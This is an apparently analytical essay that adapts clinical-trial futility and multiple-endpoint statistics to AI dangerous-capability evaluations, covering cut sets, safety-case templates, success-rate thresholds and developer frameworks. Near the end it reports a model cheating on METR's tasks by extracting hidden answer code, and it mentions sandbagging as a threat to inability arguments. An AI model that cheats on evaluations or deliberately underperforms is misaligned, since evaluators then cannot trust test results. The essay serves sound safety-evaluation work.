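If both endpoints must show a benefit, the best boundaries raise correct stops from 9% to 11.7%, but they also raise wrongful stops from 1.6% to the permitted 2.5%. The gain is modest, and nearly nine in ten trials that should stop still continue. One reason is that these percentages assume a true ratio of exactly 1.2, the most favourable ratio at which stopping still counts as correct, and trials stop more often when the effect is smaller. Another is that a ratio of 1.2 is very hard to distinguish from one of 1.35 with only half the data.

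If only the composite has to show a benefit, death is used just to decide whether to stop. The common cutoff of 0.5 then wrongly stops 6% of trials, well over the limit. A trial of 730 people records fewer deaths than one of 1,260, so its estimate of the effect on death is noisier, and a good drug more often looks bad by chance. Adding an endpoint to the futility rule can therefore do harm if the trial is too small to measure it well.

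Schüler and colleagues calculated all these figures for binding rules, because nobody can predict how often a sponsor would override a non-binding one. They also varied only the effect on death, in a single trial. The boundaries of 0.43 and 0.44 therefore illustrate the method and are not recommendations for other trials.

### At the same interim analysis or at different ones

When a trial with two co-primary endpoints has several interim analyses, it can require both endpoints to be significant at the same analysis, or it can let them reach significance at different analyses. *Sample size determination in group-sequential clinical trials with two co-primary endpoints* (Asakura, Hamasaki and colleagues, 2014) derives power and sample sizes for both rules. With the same boundaries, every trial that succeeds under the first rule also succeeds under the second. The second rule therefore has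 at least as much power, but it also accepts an early result that later data might have weakened.

*Interim evaluation of efficacy or futility in group-sequential trials* (Asakura, Hamasaki and Evans, 2016) considers several decision frameworks that cover futility as well as efficacy, for trials in which all endpoints must succeed. *Interim Monitoring for Futility in Clinical Trials With Two Co-Primary Endpoints* (Asakura, Evans and Hamasaki) proposes that the monitoring committee see not only a probability of success but also predictions of what effect sizes the trial might report if it continued, and how precise the estimates would be. These predictions can help the committee distinguish a drug that seems not to work from a trial that is too small.

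Under the "at least one" rule, timing matters for futility rather than success. Success on any endpoint at any analysis is enough, but the trial may stop for futility only once every endpoint has looked hopeless, and that may happen at different analyses for different endpoints. Suppose a trial has two endpoints, A and B. A looks hopeless at the first analysis but recovers by the second, when B looks hopeless. The trial continues if the sponsor requires both to look hopeless at the same analysis, but stops if the sponsor gave up on A at the first. Giving up on endpoints one at a time therefore stops more trials, whether or not the drug works.

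### Requiring *m* of *K* outcomes

The "all" and "at least one" rules are the extremes of a more general rule. Law, Grayling and Mander (2020), in *Multi-outcome trials with a generalised number of efficacious outcomes*, designed trials that succeed if at least *m* of *K* outcomes show an effect. At each analysis, the trial stops for success if *m* outcomes lie above an upper boundary, and for futility if *K* − *m* + 1 outcomes lie below a lower boundary. It stops for futility at that point because only *m* − 1 outcomes remain, and success requires *m*.

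If a trial has five outcomes and needs all five to succeed, it stops for futility when one is hopeless. If it needs three, it stops when three are hopeless, and if it needs only one, it stops only when all five are hopeless. Each time the number of required successes falls by one, one more outcome must be hopeless before the trial stops.

Law and colleagues illustrate the effect of timing with an example in which two of three outcomes must succeed. One outcome crosses the upper boundary at the second analysis. If the analysts count it as a success and stop measuring it, the trial ends successfully when another outcome crosses at the third analysis. If two outcomes must be above the boundary at the same analysis, the same early data can lead to failure, because the first outcome may fall back below the boundary before another crosses it.

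Their main design has two weaknesses for the present purpose. The first is that it limits the probability of a false success only for a drug with no effect on any outcome. This is adequate when success on one outcome is enough. But when two or more outcomes must succeed, the probability can exceed the limit for a drug that works on one fewer than required. The relaxed versions of the "all" rule had the same problem.

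The other weakness is that when success on one outcome is enough, the design's futility rule hardly ever stops a trial of a drug that doesn't work. At every analysis before the last, the lower boundary is the mirror image of the upper one, so to cross it an outcome has to look as harmful as a successful outcome looks beneficial. If the drug has no effect, each outcome is as likely to fall below the lower boundary as to rise above the upper one. With a false-success rate of 2.5%, a single outcome therefore falls below the lower boundary at an interim analysis in only about 2.5% of trials, and the trial stops for futility only if all the outcomes do so together.

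### A liver trial with two alternative endpoints

A more effective futility rule for alternative endpoints comes from research on non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH), a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. *Designing an exploratory phase 2b platform trial in NASH* (Meyer, Mesenbrink et al., 2022) simulates a *platform trial*, which tests several drugs under one protocol and lets new ones join over time. The two endpoints are resolution of NASH without worse liver scarring, and reduced scarring without worse NASH. According to the paper, the FDA recommends showing an effect on either endpoint, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) on both.

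Meyer and colleagues followed the FDA, so a drug succeeds if it meets the criteria on either endpoint and is dropped for futility only if it fails on both. Their paper's title nevertheless calls the endpoints "co-primary". A drug fails on an endpoint if its probability of beating the control by a fixed margin is below 20% at the first interim analysis or below 30% at the second. The margin is 25 percentage points for resolution of NASH and 10 for scarring.

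With 75 patients per group, these rules removed about 60% of the drugs that were no better than placebo by the first interim analysis and about 80% by the second. Even the first figure is far above the 25% in the example with two independent endpoints and a cutoff of 0.5, mostly because the margins are demanding. By a rough normal approximation, a useless drug fails the 25-point criterion for NASH resolution more than 99% of the time at the first analysis, and the 10-point criterion for scarring about 59% of the time. Whether the trial drops the drug therefore depends almost entirely on the scarring result. If the trial followed EMA's recommendation with the same margins, failure on NASH resolution would be enough to drop a drug, and the trial would drop nearly every useless drug at the first analysis.

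With margins this high, the trial may also drop drugs with small but real effects. Meyer and colleagues accept this because they want to advance only drugs that can compete with others in development. Someone who wanted to rule out even a small effect could not use such margins.

An early stop also may not save much. Each outcome takes a year to observe, and at the assumed recruitment rate, all 750 patients in the smaller version of the trial had enrolled before its first interim analysis. Stopping for futility could therefore shorten that trial but not reduce the number of patients.

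### Dropping one endpoint while others continue

A trial that cannot stop as a whole may still stop measuring some of its endpoints. This helps when the measurements are expensive or invasive, as biopsies are. Under the "at least one" rule, the sponsor can drop a hopeless endpoint and continue with the rest. Under the "all" rule, a hopeless endpoint ends the trial, so the only endpoints worth dropping are those that have already succeeded.

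*A Preplanned Multi‐Stage Platform Trial for Discovering Multiple Superior Treatments* (Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues, 2024) applies the same logic to treatments. Each treatment leaves the trial once it proves superior or futile, and the trial ends only when all have left. In the Women's Health Initiative, a very large prevention study, researchers stopped pursuing the cardiovascular endpoints of hormone therapy in 2002 and the cancer endpoints in 2005, but continued to follow participants for dementia.

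A trial of tetrodotoxin for cancer pain shows what can go wrong when the plan changes after an interim analysis. *Tetrodotoxin for Moderate to Severe Cancer-Related Pain* reports that, after 60 patients, a monitoring committee found that the composite endpoint would be futile but that one or more of its three components, pain and two aspects of quality of life, might not be. After discussions with Canada's drug regulator, the trial's organisers made pain a second primary endpoint and allowed the trial to succeed on either pain or the composite, with a Bonferroni correction for two endpoints. This change meant that a trial that was futile under its original rule no longer was. But the correction assumes that the two endpoints were chosen in advance, so it does not account for choosing among three components based on their interim results.

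Dropping a group for futility can also protect against false claims. *BOP2-ENR* divides patients by a biomarker that predicts who will benefit. If the drug looks futile in biomarker-negative patients, the trial stops enrolling them and continues with the positive group. Otherwise, investigators can claim a benefit for both groups from their pooled results. Strong results in the positive group could make the pooled test positive even if the drug did nothing for the negative group. But investigators can make a joint claim only if the negative group passes futility monitoring, so the probability of a false joint claim cannot exceed the probability that it passes. When Takeda and colleagues removed this safeguard, the error rate rose to nearly 100%. A sponsor who overrode the futility rule for the negative group would lose this limit on false claims, although overriding a futility rule is harmless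 in an ordinary non-binding design.

### Controlling the risk of dropping a working endpoint

Many sequential methods limit the probability of falsely claiming an effect but not the probability of wrongly dropping an endpoint. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error*, limit both. For each endpoint, analysts keep a score that rises with evidence of an effect and falls with evidence against it. They claim an effect if the score reaches an upper threshold, drop the endpoint if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise collect more data on it.

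The limits relax as decisions accumulate, as in the Holm procedure. Let β be the tolerated probability of wrongly dropping at least one of *k* endpoints. The analysts set the lower limit for the first drop so that a working endpoint would reach it with probability at most β/*k*. For the second drop, that probability is at most β/(*k* − 1), and so on. The probability of any wrongful drop stays at or below β, by the same proof as for Holm. The upper limits control false claims in the same way. *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) derives both guarantees from a single theorem, and they hold however the endpoints are correlated.

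Bartroff and Song give an example with three streams of successes and failures, testing in each whether the success rate is at most 40% or at least 60%. In one run, two streams each have six successes in seven observations, which is enough to claim the higher rate. The third continues to ten observations, has only two successes, and is classified as having the lower rate. In another run, the third stream has five successes in seven, which is enough to claim the higher rate only because that claim has already been made for the other two. The procedure gives no guarantee for rates between 40% and 60%, where either conclusion is acceptable.

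A sponsor who only needs to decide whether the drug has any effect does not need this much protection. To conclude that it has none, the sponsor can test each endpoint at the full β instead of β/*k*. The stricter limits are worth the extra data only if it also matters which endpoints have an effect.

A related procedure in Bartroff and Song (2013), *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, offers too little protection for this purpose because it limits the average share of mistakes among the dropped endpoints. They mention a diabetes trial with 34 measurements of nerve function. Suppose a treatment improved one of these and the analysts dropped all 34 every time. The share of mistakes would be 1/34, or 2.9%, which is within a 5% limit, but the conclusion that the treatment improved nothing would always be wrong. Bartroff and Song also warn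 that a cap on the sample size can make it impossible to limit both false claims and missed effects. For that case they offer a version that stops early only to claim effects and no longer guarantees a limit on missed ones.

### Most of the research concerns the "all" rule

Most published work on futility with several endpoints is about trials that must succeed on all of them. Law and colleagues list eight multi-stage designs from a review by Hamasaki and others, and all eight require success on every endpoint. Only four of the designs allow a stop for futility, and three of those handle just two endpoints. The review covered only co-primary endpoints, so this list alone cannot show that most work has this focus. But the same focus appears in the book *Group-sequential clinical trials with multiple co-objectives* (Hamasaki, Asakura and colleagues, 2016) and in newer work such as *Seamless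 phase 2/3 design for trials with multiple co-primary endpoints* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Schüler and colleagues also found few methods that combine several endpoints with futility stopping.

The "all" rule probably attracts this attention because it makes futility stops more useful and more frequent. Trials that use it are large, and a single bad endpoint can end them. Under the "at least one" rule, a sponsor gains less from a futility rule because every endpoint has to fail before the trial can stop for futility.

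Meyer and colleagues consider two alternative endpoints, as does *BOP2-ENR*, and the symmetric boundaries of Law and colleagues are of little use for futility when one outcome is enough. For co-primary endpoints, Schüler and colleagues worked out the boundaries that give the most correct stops for a given rate of wrongful ones, but none of these designs includes such boundaries for alternative endpoints. Few studies with more than two endpoints have examined how quickly correct stops become rare as endpoints are added, or how much correlation offsets this. This gap affects evaluators who apply the any-pathway rule to 20 pathways.

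## When success on one pathway makes a capability present

A regulator can decide that less scarring is reason enough to approve a burn treatment. An evaluator cannot simply decide that success on a test task amounts to an ability to cause harm, because that is a question of fact. Under the any-pathway rule, the evaluator's argument rests on three premises:

- *Sufficiency*: completing any one of the listed pathways is enough to bring about the harm.
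- *Tracking*: the model reaches the threshold rate on a hazard task if, and only if, the pathway that the task represents is open to it outside the test.
- *Coverage*: a model that can help cause the harm can do so by at least one listed pathway.

Write Tᵢ for "the model reaches the threshold rate on task *i*", Oᵢ for "pathway *i* is open to the model" and H for "the model can help cause the harm". A report of presence needs these inferences for only one pathway:

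Tᵢ ⇒ Oᵢ ⇒ H.

Tracking justifies the first arrow and sufficiency the second. Coverage plays no part, so a gap in the list cannot invalidate a report of presence. A report of absence needs a different argument:

no Tᵢ for any *i* ⇒ no Oᵢ for any *i* ⇒ not H.

Here the second arrow depends on coverage, not on sufficiency. If a listed pathway would not lead to the harm, the evaluator has wasted effort closing it but has not reached a wrong conclusion.

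Both verdicts depend on how closely the task tracks the real route. A task that is easier than the route can lead to a false alarm, and a harder one can lead to a false all-clear. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but failing sets no upper bound, because better tools or further training might still bring success. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several.

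### "Or" between pathways, "and" within them

Success on any one pathway is enough, but a pathway succeeds only if all its steps do. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) divides chatbot misuse into three stages: the model has to know something hazardous, the user has to get past its refusals, and the answer has to be usable. Across 12 commercial models tested on chemistry and biology, scores for these stages correlated at only 0.33 to 0.56. A model that knows a lot may still refuse reliably, so a high score on one stage is weak evidence that the whole pathway would succeed.

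The same applies to long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in 9 milestones, including stealing credentials and moving between machines, and aims to extract data from a protected database. The steps form one pathway, and a model that completes 31 of them has not stolen the data. Partial credit helps compare models, but it cannot by itself make a pathway count as open.

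Different pathways may also share steps. Suppose a red team lists three routes, A-B-C, A-D and E-C, in which each letter is a step. The capability is present if the model can do

(A and B and C) or (A and D) or (E and C).

Instead of testing each route from start to finish, the evaluator can rule out all three by showing that two steps, A and C, are out of reach. Without A, the model cannot complete A-B-C or A-D, and without C, it cannot complete E-C. Reliability engineers, who study how the failure of parts brings down a system, call a combination that blocks every route a *cut set*. The cut sets with no unnecessary steps here are {A, C}, {A, E}, {C, D} and {B, D, E}. No single step is enough, because A-D and E-C have no steps in common.

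If the model succeeds at A, the evaluator can no longer use the cut sets {A, C} and {A, E}, and has to show that the model can do neither C nor D, or that it can do none of B, D and E. But success at A does not make the capability present, because no route consists of A alone. Even success at A and D in separate tests would not quite establish that the capability is present, since the model might be unable to do one after the other.

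Steps have success rates too, so "out of reach" needs a definition. A model cannot complete both A and D more often than it completes A, so if it completes A in fewer than 5% of attempts, every route through A is below a 5% threshold. A route can also fall below the threshold when none of its steps do. If the model completes A in 20% of attempts, and D in 20% of the attempts where it completed A, it completes the route in only 4% of attempts. A cut-set test may therefore fail to close a pathway that is in fact closed, but this error is on the side of caution.

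A test understates the risk if it allows fewer tries at a step than a real attacker would have. A model that succeeds at A in 4% of tries has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. If an attacker can repeat A without penalty before moving on to D, the test must let the model do the same.

A cut set also fails if someone else can supply the missing step. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used progress that a different model had already made, which saved time and money. Suppose an attacker can obtain A this way, or by hiring someone. The route A-D then requires only D from the model, so an all-clear based on {A, C} would be wrong if the model can do D. The cut sets {C, D} and {B, D, E} would still close all three routes. An evaluator should therefore prefer steps that attackers cannot easily get elsewhere.

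### A template for arguing that a model is unable to attack

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template uses an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The argument proceeds from risk models to proxy tasks and then to evaluation.

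A *risk model* combines a threat actor, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system does not make this person as effective as someone at a higher skill level, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice".

The proxy tasks for this risk model are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the AI system must retrieve a hidden string from a target system. One set tests whether it can find vulnerabilities and the other whether it can exploit them. To set the pass marks, the evaluators need to know how well people at each skill level do without the AI system. If the AI system fails either set, the risk model is of no concern, because the attacker needs both abilities. Goemans and colleagues combine "and" and "or" in the same way as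 a cut set. The developer must rule out every risk model, but one missing ability is enough to rule out each.

The evaluation may need several set-ups. A skilled attacker could build an autonomous agent around the model, and this agent might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting with the model, so an experiment with human users would not be enough. The developer must also argue that the tests brought out the model's full ability. This requires ruling out both insufficient effort by the evaluators and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

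Since nobody can test every combination of actor, attack and target, Goemans and colleagues ask developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system cannot enable these, they consider it unlikely that it poses a serious risk elsewhere. But what is easy for people may not be easy for a model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. In the abstract example, experts might consider A-D the easiest route, but a model that fails at D might still succeed through E-C. Testing only the easiest risk models is therefore most reasonable when the evaluator can identify the step the model cannot do and show that the other routes also need it.

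Goemans and colleagues also presume that many acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose that all 20 pathways in the running example have a success rate of 4%, just below the threshold. An all-clear would be correct under the any-pathway rule, yet an attacker who tried each pathway once would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. Twenty tries at a single pathway would give the same chance, so the number of pathways makes no difference to an attacker who can repeat attempts freely. The number does matter when each pathway allows only one try, for example because a failed attack alerts the defenders. In that case, the evaluator needs a lower threshold for each pathway.

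### Thresholds worded as "either ... or"

AI developers have written the any-pathway rule into their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and all three Critical thresholds contain the word "OR" in capitals. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is "either (leading indicator) a superhuman research-scientist agent OR (lagging indicator)" the cause of a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

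The Critical threshold for cybersecurity also has two alternatives. A model meets it if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attack strategies against such targets when given only a high-level goal. These are different abilities, whereas the two indicators of self-improvement are an early and a late sign of the same one. In both categories, meeting either alternative is enough to reach the threshold.

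Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will consider the threshold for automated AI research met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or there is "dramatic acceleration" of the pace of AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress, and it must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible. Rapid progress that came only from hiring more people would not meet the second condition.

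OpenAI's recent decision about its model Astra shows what such wording implies. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This matches the first alternative, so under the framework OpenAI did not also need to show that Astra could devise novel strategies. To rule out a critical capability, it would have needed evidence against both alternatives. In August it had neither established one alternative nor excluded both, so it had no grounds to report the capability as either present or absent.

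The cyber threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework describes what a model "can" do without giving a success rate, so evaluators who apply it to test results have to decide how often a model must succeed to meet it. The wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

### Success or failure on part of a route

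In the template by Goemans and colleagues, each set of proxy tasks tests an ability that the attacker needs, so a set is informative mainly when the model fails it. Success on one set shows only that the attacker will not fail for lack of that ability.

A task with many steps can still cover only part of a pathway. The 32 steps of The Last Ones run from reconnaissance to the takeover of a whole network, but they begin after the attacker has gained access to it. The simulation also has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on this task. This supports the limited conclusion that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone has already gained access. That is enough to report the capability as present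 if the listed pathway is an attack on such a network by someone with access. If the pathway begins outside the network or leads through a well-defended one, the task covers only part of it.

Failure partway through a long task is also ambiguous. AISI's other test, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show weakness in attacking the equipment itself. The failed attempts are evidence against the model's ability to complete the whole route, but they provide no evidence about an attacker who is already past the ordinary network. To test the later steps, an evaluator would have to start some attempts beyond that network.

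AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This doesn't prove that the earlier version could have done so, because the newer one was stronger in general. But an all-clear for the earlier version would soon have been out of date, even though the model's name had not changed.

### One success and a success rate

Neither one success nor a few failures are enough to prove whether a pathway is open. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would have failed 70% of the time, five attempts would all have failed 17% of the time, and ten would all have failed 3% of the time. AISI ran only five attempts with the full budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) for each of four earlier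 models, including Claude Opus 4.5. None completed the attack. If a 5% chance of missing the capability is acceptable, five failures rule out only success rates above 45%, so any of these models might have been as capable of the attack as Mythos Preview.

Three successes in ten attempts are enough to show that the pathway is open at a threshold of 5%. If the true success rate were exactly 5%, three or more successes would occur only 1.2% of the time. A single success would be weak evidence, since ten attempts would produce at least one 40% of the time at that rate. Even with three successes, the actual rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%. If the rate were at the lower end of this range, all ten attempts would fail about half the time.

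Requiring success in most attempts, as one might when judging whether a model is a reliable assistant, would be a mistake because an attacker can run a model several times. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, so a majority standard would count the pathway as open to that version but closed to the older one.

These rates also depend on the compute budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on AISI's two simulations and finds that performance rises with the computing power used per attempt, with no plateau. AISI likewise expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million tokens. If an evaluation finds that a capability is present, that finding therefore still holds for an attacker with a larger budget, but a finding that it is absent may not.

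An apparent success can also be a grading error. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts can raise a false alarm as easily as a true success rate of 1% can raise a real one. Capture-the-flag tasks reduce this risk because the model either submits the hidden string or doesn't. Evaluators can also read the full record of every apparent success, which takes little time when successes are rare.

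### When the model cheats

Some successes come from cheating rather than from luck or grading errors. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

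METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Attempts with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
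| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

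When a model cheats on a task, the evaluator cannot tell from that attempt whether the model could have solved the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure makes it harder to report the capability as present and easier to give an all-clear. Counting it as a success has the opposite effect, so neither scoring method is cautious for both verdicts. An evaluator could report the capability as present only if that result holds with cheating counted as failure, and give an all-clear only if that result holds with cheating counted as success. If neither condition is met, the evaluator should fix the loophole and run the task again.

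Discarding the affected attempts reduces the evidence. In the running example, if the model cheats in 4 of 59 attempts on a pathway and fails the other 55, the miss probability rises from just under 5% to 6%. The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative. If the model cheats mainly when it cannot find a proper solution, discarding those attempts makes it look more capable than it is. METR found that discarding cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

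The evaluator should also ask whether the trick would work outside the test. Stealing an answer key works only on a test that has one, but a real attacker may be able to use a strategy that the task forbids. A model that uses such a strategy has failed the task as written, but it may have revealed a pathway that was missing from the list.

### Are narrow successes enough?

Under the any-pathway rule, a model that succeeds on one of 20 pathways receives the same verdict as a model that succeeds on all of them, even if the one success is on an obscure task. The rule may therefore seem too easy to trigger, but an attacker needs only one route and will choose one that works, so failures on the other 19 don't protect the victim.

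The objection is stronger if the narrow success would not be enough to cause harm, because the sufficiency premise is then false. The remedy is to correct the list by adding the missing steps to the pathway, choosing a better-defended target or setting a higher threshold rate. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is strict in this way, since it requires exploits in "many" hardened systems and an exploit in one system would not meet it.

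Evaluators should make these corrections before testing, for the same reason that the FDA wants sponsors to choose their endpoints in advance. If evaluators decide after every success that the task was too easy, they can never report the capability as present under the rule. They can still discard a success for a specific fault, such as a scoring bug, if they would have taken the same fault as seriously in a failed attempt.

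A developer can also limit the burden of a narrow success by matching the safeguards to the pathway on which the model succeeded. OpenAI's framework does this only in part. A model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement needs stronger security, while one that reaches the High threshold for biology also needs safeguards against misuse before release. But within a category, a model that meets one of the two alternatives for the Critical threshold faces the same requirements as a model that meets both. The objection still partly applies there, and it becomes stronger as pathways are added, because each one is another opportunity for a false alarm.

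### Pathways that nobody listed

Coverage is the hardest premise to defend. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators will probably overlook some threats, partly because AI models learn so differently from people. A language model also trained on genomic data, for instance, might identify biological threats that human experts miss. Goemans and colleagues likewise say that uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

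AISI reports that an AI model found an overlooked way for an ordinary user of a shared computer system to reach other users' data, at a cost of less than £150. The attack exploited a misconfiguration and required five steps in sequence. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

For misuse by people, the list does not have to include every possible route. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess this risk if evaluators were better than attackers at finding and exploiting routes, although they think current evaluations do not meet this standard. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but lose them if thieves obtain the model's weights. AISI's example suggests that evaluators should also use the model itself to search for routes, since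 attackers with access to it can do the same. The standard does not help with an AI system that pursues harmful aims of its own, because it may use abilities that no human has managed to bring out.

A well-chosen cut set can also close some pathways that are not on the list. Suppose the red team in the abstract example overlooked a route A-F. Showing that A and C are out of reach closes this route too, but showing the same for C and D does not. This is a reason to choose steps that almost any route to the harm would need. Ideally those steps are also hard to replace, since {A, C} was the weaker choice when an attacker could obtain A elsewhere.

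Goemans and colleagues deal with the remaining gap by testing the model on conventional attacks and relying on monitoring after release to detect novel ones, with a plan for taking the system offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm may occur faster than the developer can respond, and that commercial incentives discourage withdrawing a model. A developer that has published the weights cannot effectively withdraw the model. Monitoring can limit the damage if the list misses an attack, but it provides no evidence before release that the list is complete.

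More attempts on the listed pathways do not show whether an unlisted pathway is open. Suppose that, after an all-clear, there is a 2% chance that a listed pathway is open and an independent 10% chance that an unlisted one is. The probability that at least one pathway is open is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%. Even unlimited testing of the listed pathways could reduce this only to 10%, so the evaluator would gain more from looking for unlisted pathways.

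## Which errors grow with the number of pathways

Adding an overlooked pathway to the list improves coverage but also adds a test that can go wrong. A longer list does not raise the limit on the probability of a false all-clear, but it makes false alarms much more likely and can leave a higher residual risk.

In the running example, the evaluator gives an all-clear only if the model fails 59 attempts on each of 20 pathways. If the model's true success rate on a pathway is exactly at the 5% threshold, it has a 4.85% chance of failing all 59 attempts, which most of the calculations below round to 5%. The calculations assume that results on different pathways are independent, except where they allow for correlation.

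### A false all-clear for a given model

If a model succeeds at exactly the threshold rate on one open pathway and never succeeds on the other 19, it gets an all-clear whenever it fails all 59 attempts on the open one. The probability of this is 5%, the same as if the list contained only the open pathway. Adding more closed pathways cannot raise this probability, because each one adds a condition for the all-clear and removes none.

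If two independent pathways are open at the threshold, a false all-clear requires the model to fail on both by chance, so its probability falls to 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. With five such pathways, it is about 3 in 10 million. Correlation between pathways can weaken this protection. If the model always fails on both pathways or on neither, the probability is 5% again. It can't go higher, by the earlier argument for intersection-union tests.

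The 5% limit thus describes the hardest model to catch, which has a single dangerous ability that only just reaches the threshold. A model with many routes to the harm is usually easier to catch.

### Missing one of several open pathways

A developer may also need to know which pathways are open, because different hazards call for different safeguards. Filtering questions about pathogens does nothing against hacking, for example. Suppose the evaluator judges each pathway separately, and the developer adds a safeguard wherever the model succeeded at least once. If five pathways are open at the threshold, the evaluator will almost certainly notice that the model is dangerous, but the probability of missing at least one pathway, and so leaving it without a safeguard, is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. If all 20 are open, it is 64%.

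*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) distinguishes the familywise error rate from the *per-family error rate*, which is the expected number of errors. Here the evaluator misses 5 × 5%, or 0.25, open pathways on average. Correlation between the tests changes the 23% chance of missing at least one pathway, but not this average. If the five tests always went wrong together, that chance would be only 5%, but the evaluator would miss all five pathways when it happened. The average is the better guide if each unguarded pathway adds about the same expected harm, while the chance of missing at least one matters more if a single gap would be a disaster.

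A Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of missing any open pathway at or below 5% by lowering the miss probability for each pathway to 0.25%, which takes 117 straight failures instead of 59. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002), from what is now the European Medicines Agency (EMA), describes a less demanding procedure. A sponsor may rank the endpoints in advance and test them in that order at the full level α, if it makes no claim about the first endpoint that fails or any endpoint below it.

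An evaluator could likewise rank the pathways before testing, clear them in order after 59 failures each, and stop at the first one on which the model succeeds. The developer then adds safeguards for that pathway and every later one, whatever the later results. The evaluator can clear an open pathway by mistake only after missing the first open one in the ranking, so the probability of any such mistake is at most 5%. However, one success near the top of the ranking can lead to safeguards for many closed pathways. The evaluator can make this less likely by putting the pathways on which success seems most likely at the end.

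### False alarms

Suppose a model's success rate is 0.1% on every pathway, one-fiftieth of the threshold. It has a 94% chance (0.999^59) of failing all 59 attempts on a given pathway. But it has only a 31% chance of failing all 1,180 attempts on the 20 pathways, so 69% of the time it is wrongly denied an all-clear.

A safe model can become less likely to get an all-clear as pathways are added, just as a drug trial loses power when it must show an effect on every endpoint. This happens when the recorded success rate is small but not zero. With accurate grading, a model that never succeeds gets an all-clear however many pathways are tested, and one with a success rate of 0.01% gets an all-clear on all 20 pathways 89% of the time. But if the grader wrongly marks one failed attempt in a thousand as a success, even a model with no ability gets an all-clear only 31% of the time.

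Whether a stray success becomes a false alarm depends on what the evaluator does with it. An evaluator who reports the capability as present after any success raises a false alarm in 69% of such evaluations. One who only withholds the all-clear has made no false claim, though the developer may still have to delay the release or add safeguards. To limit false alarms, the evaluator can require more successes before reporting the capability as present:

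| Successes required on a pathway, out of 59 | False alarm: one pathway just below 5% | False alarm: 20 pathways just below 5% | Chance of detecting a pathway with a 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Nearly 100% | 99.8% |
| 7 | 2.7% | 43% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 1.3% | 7% |

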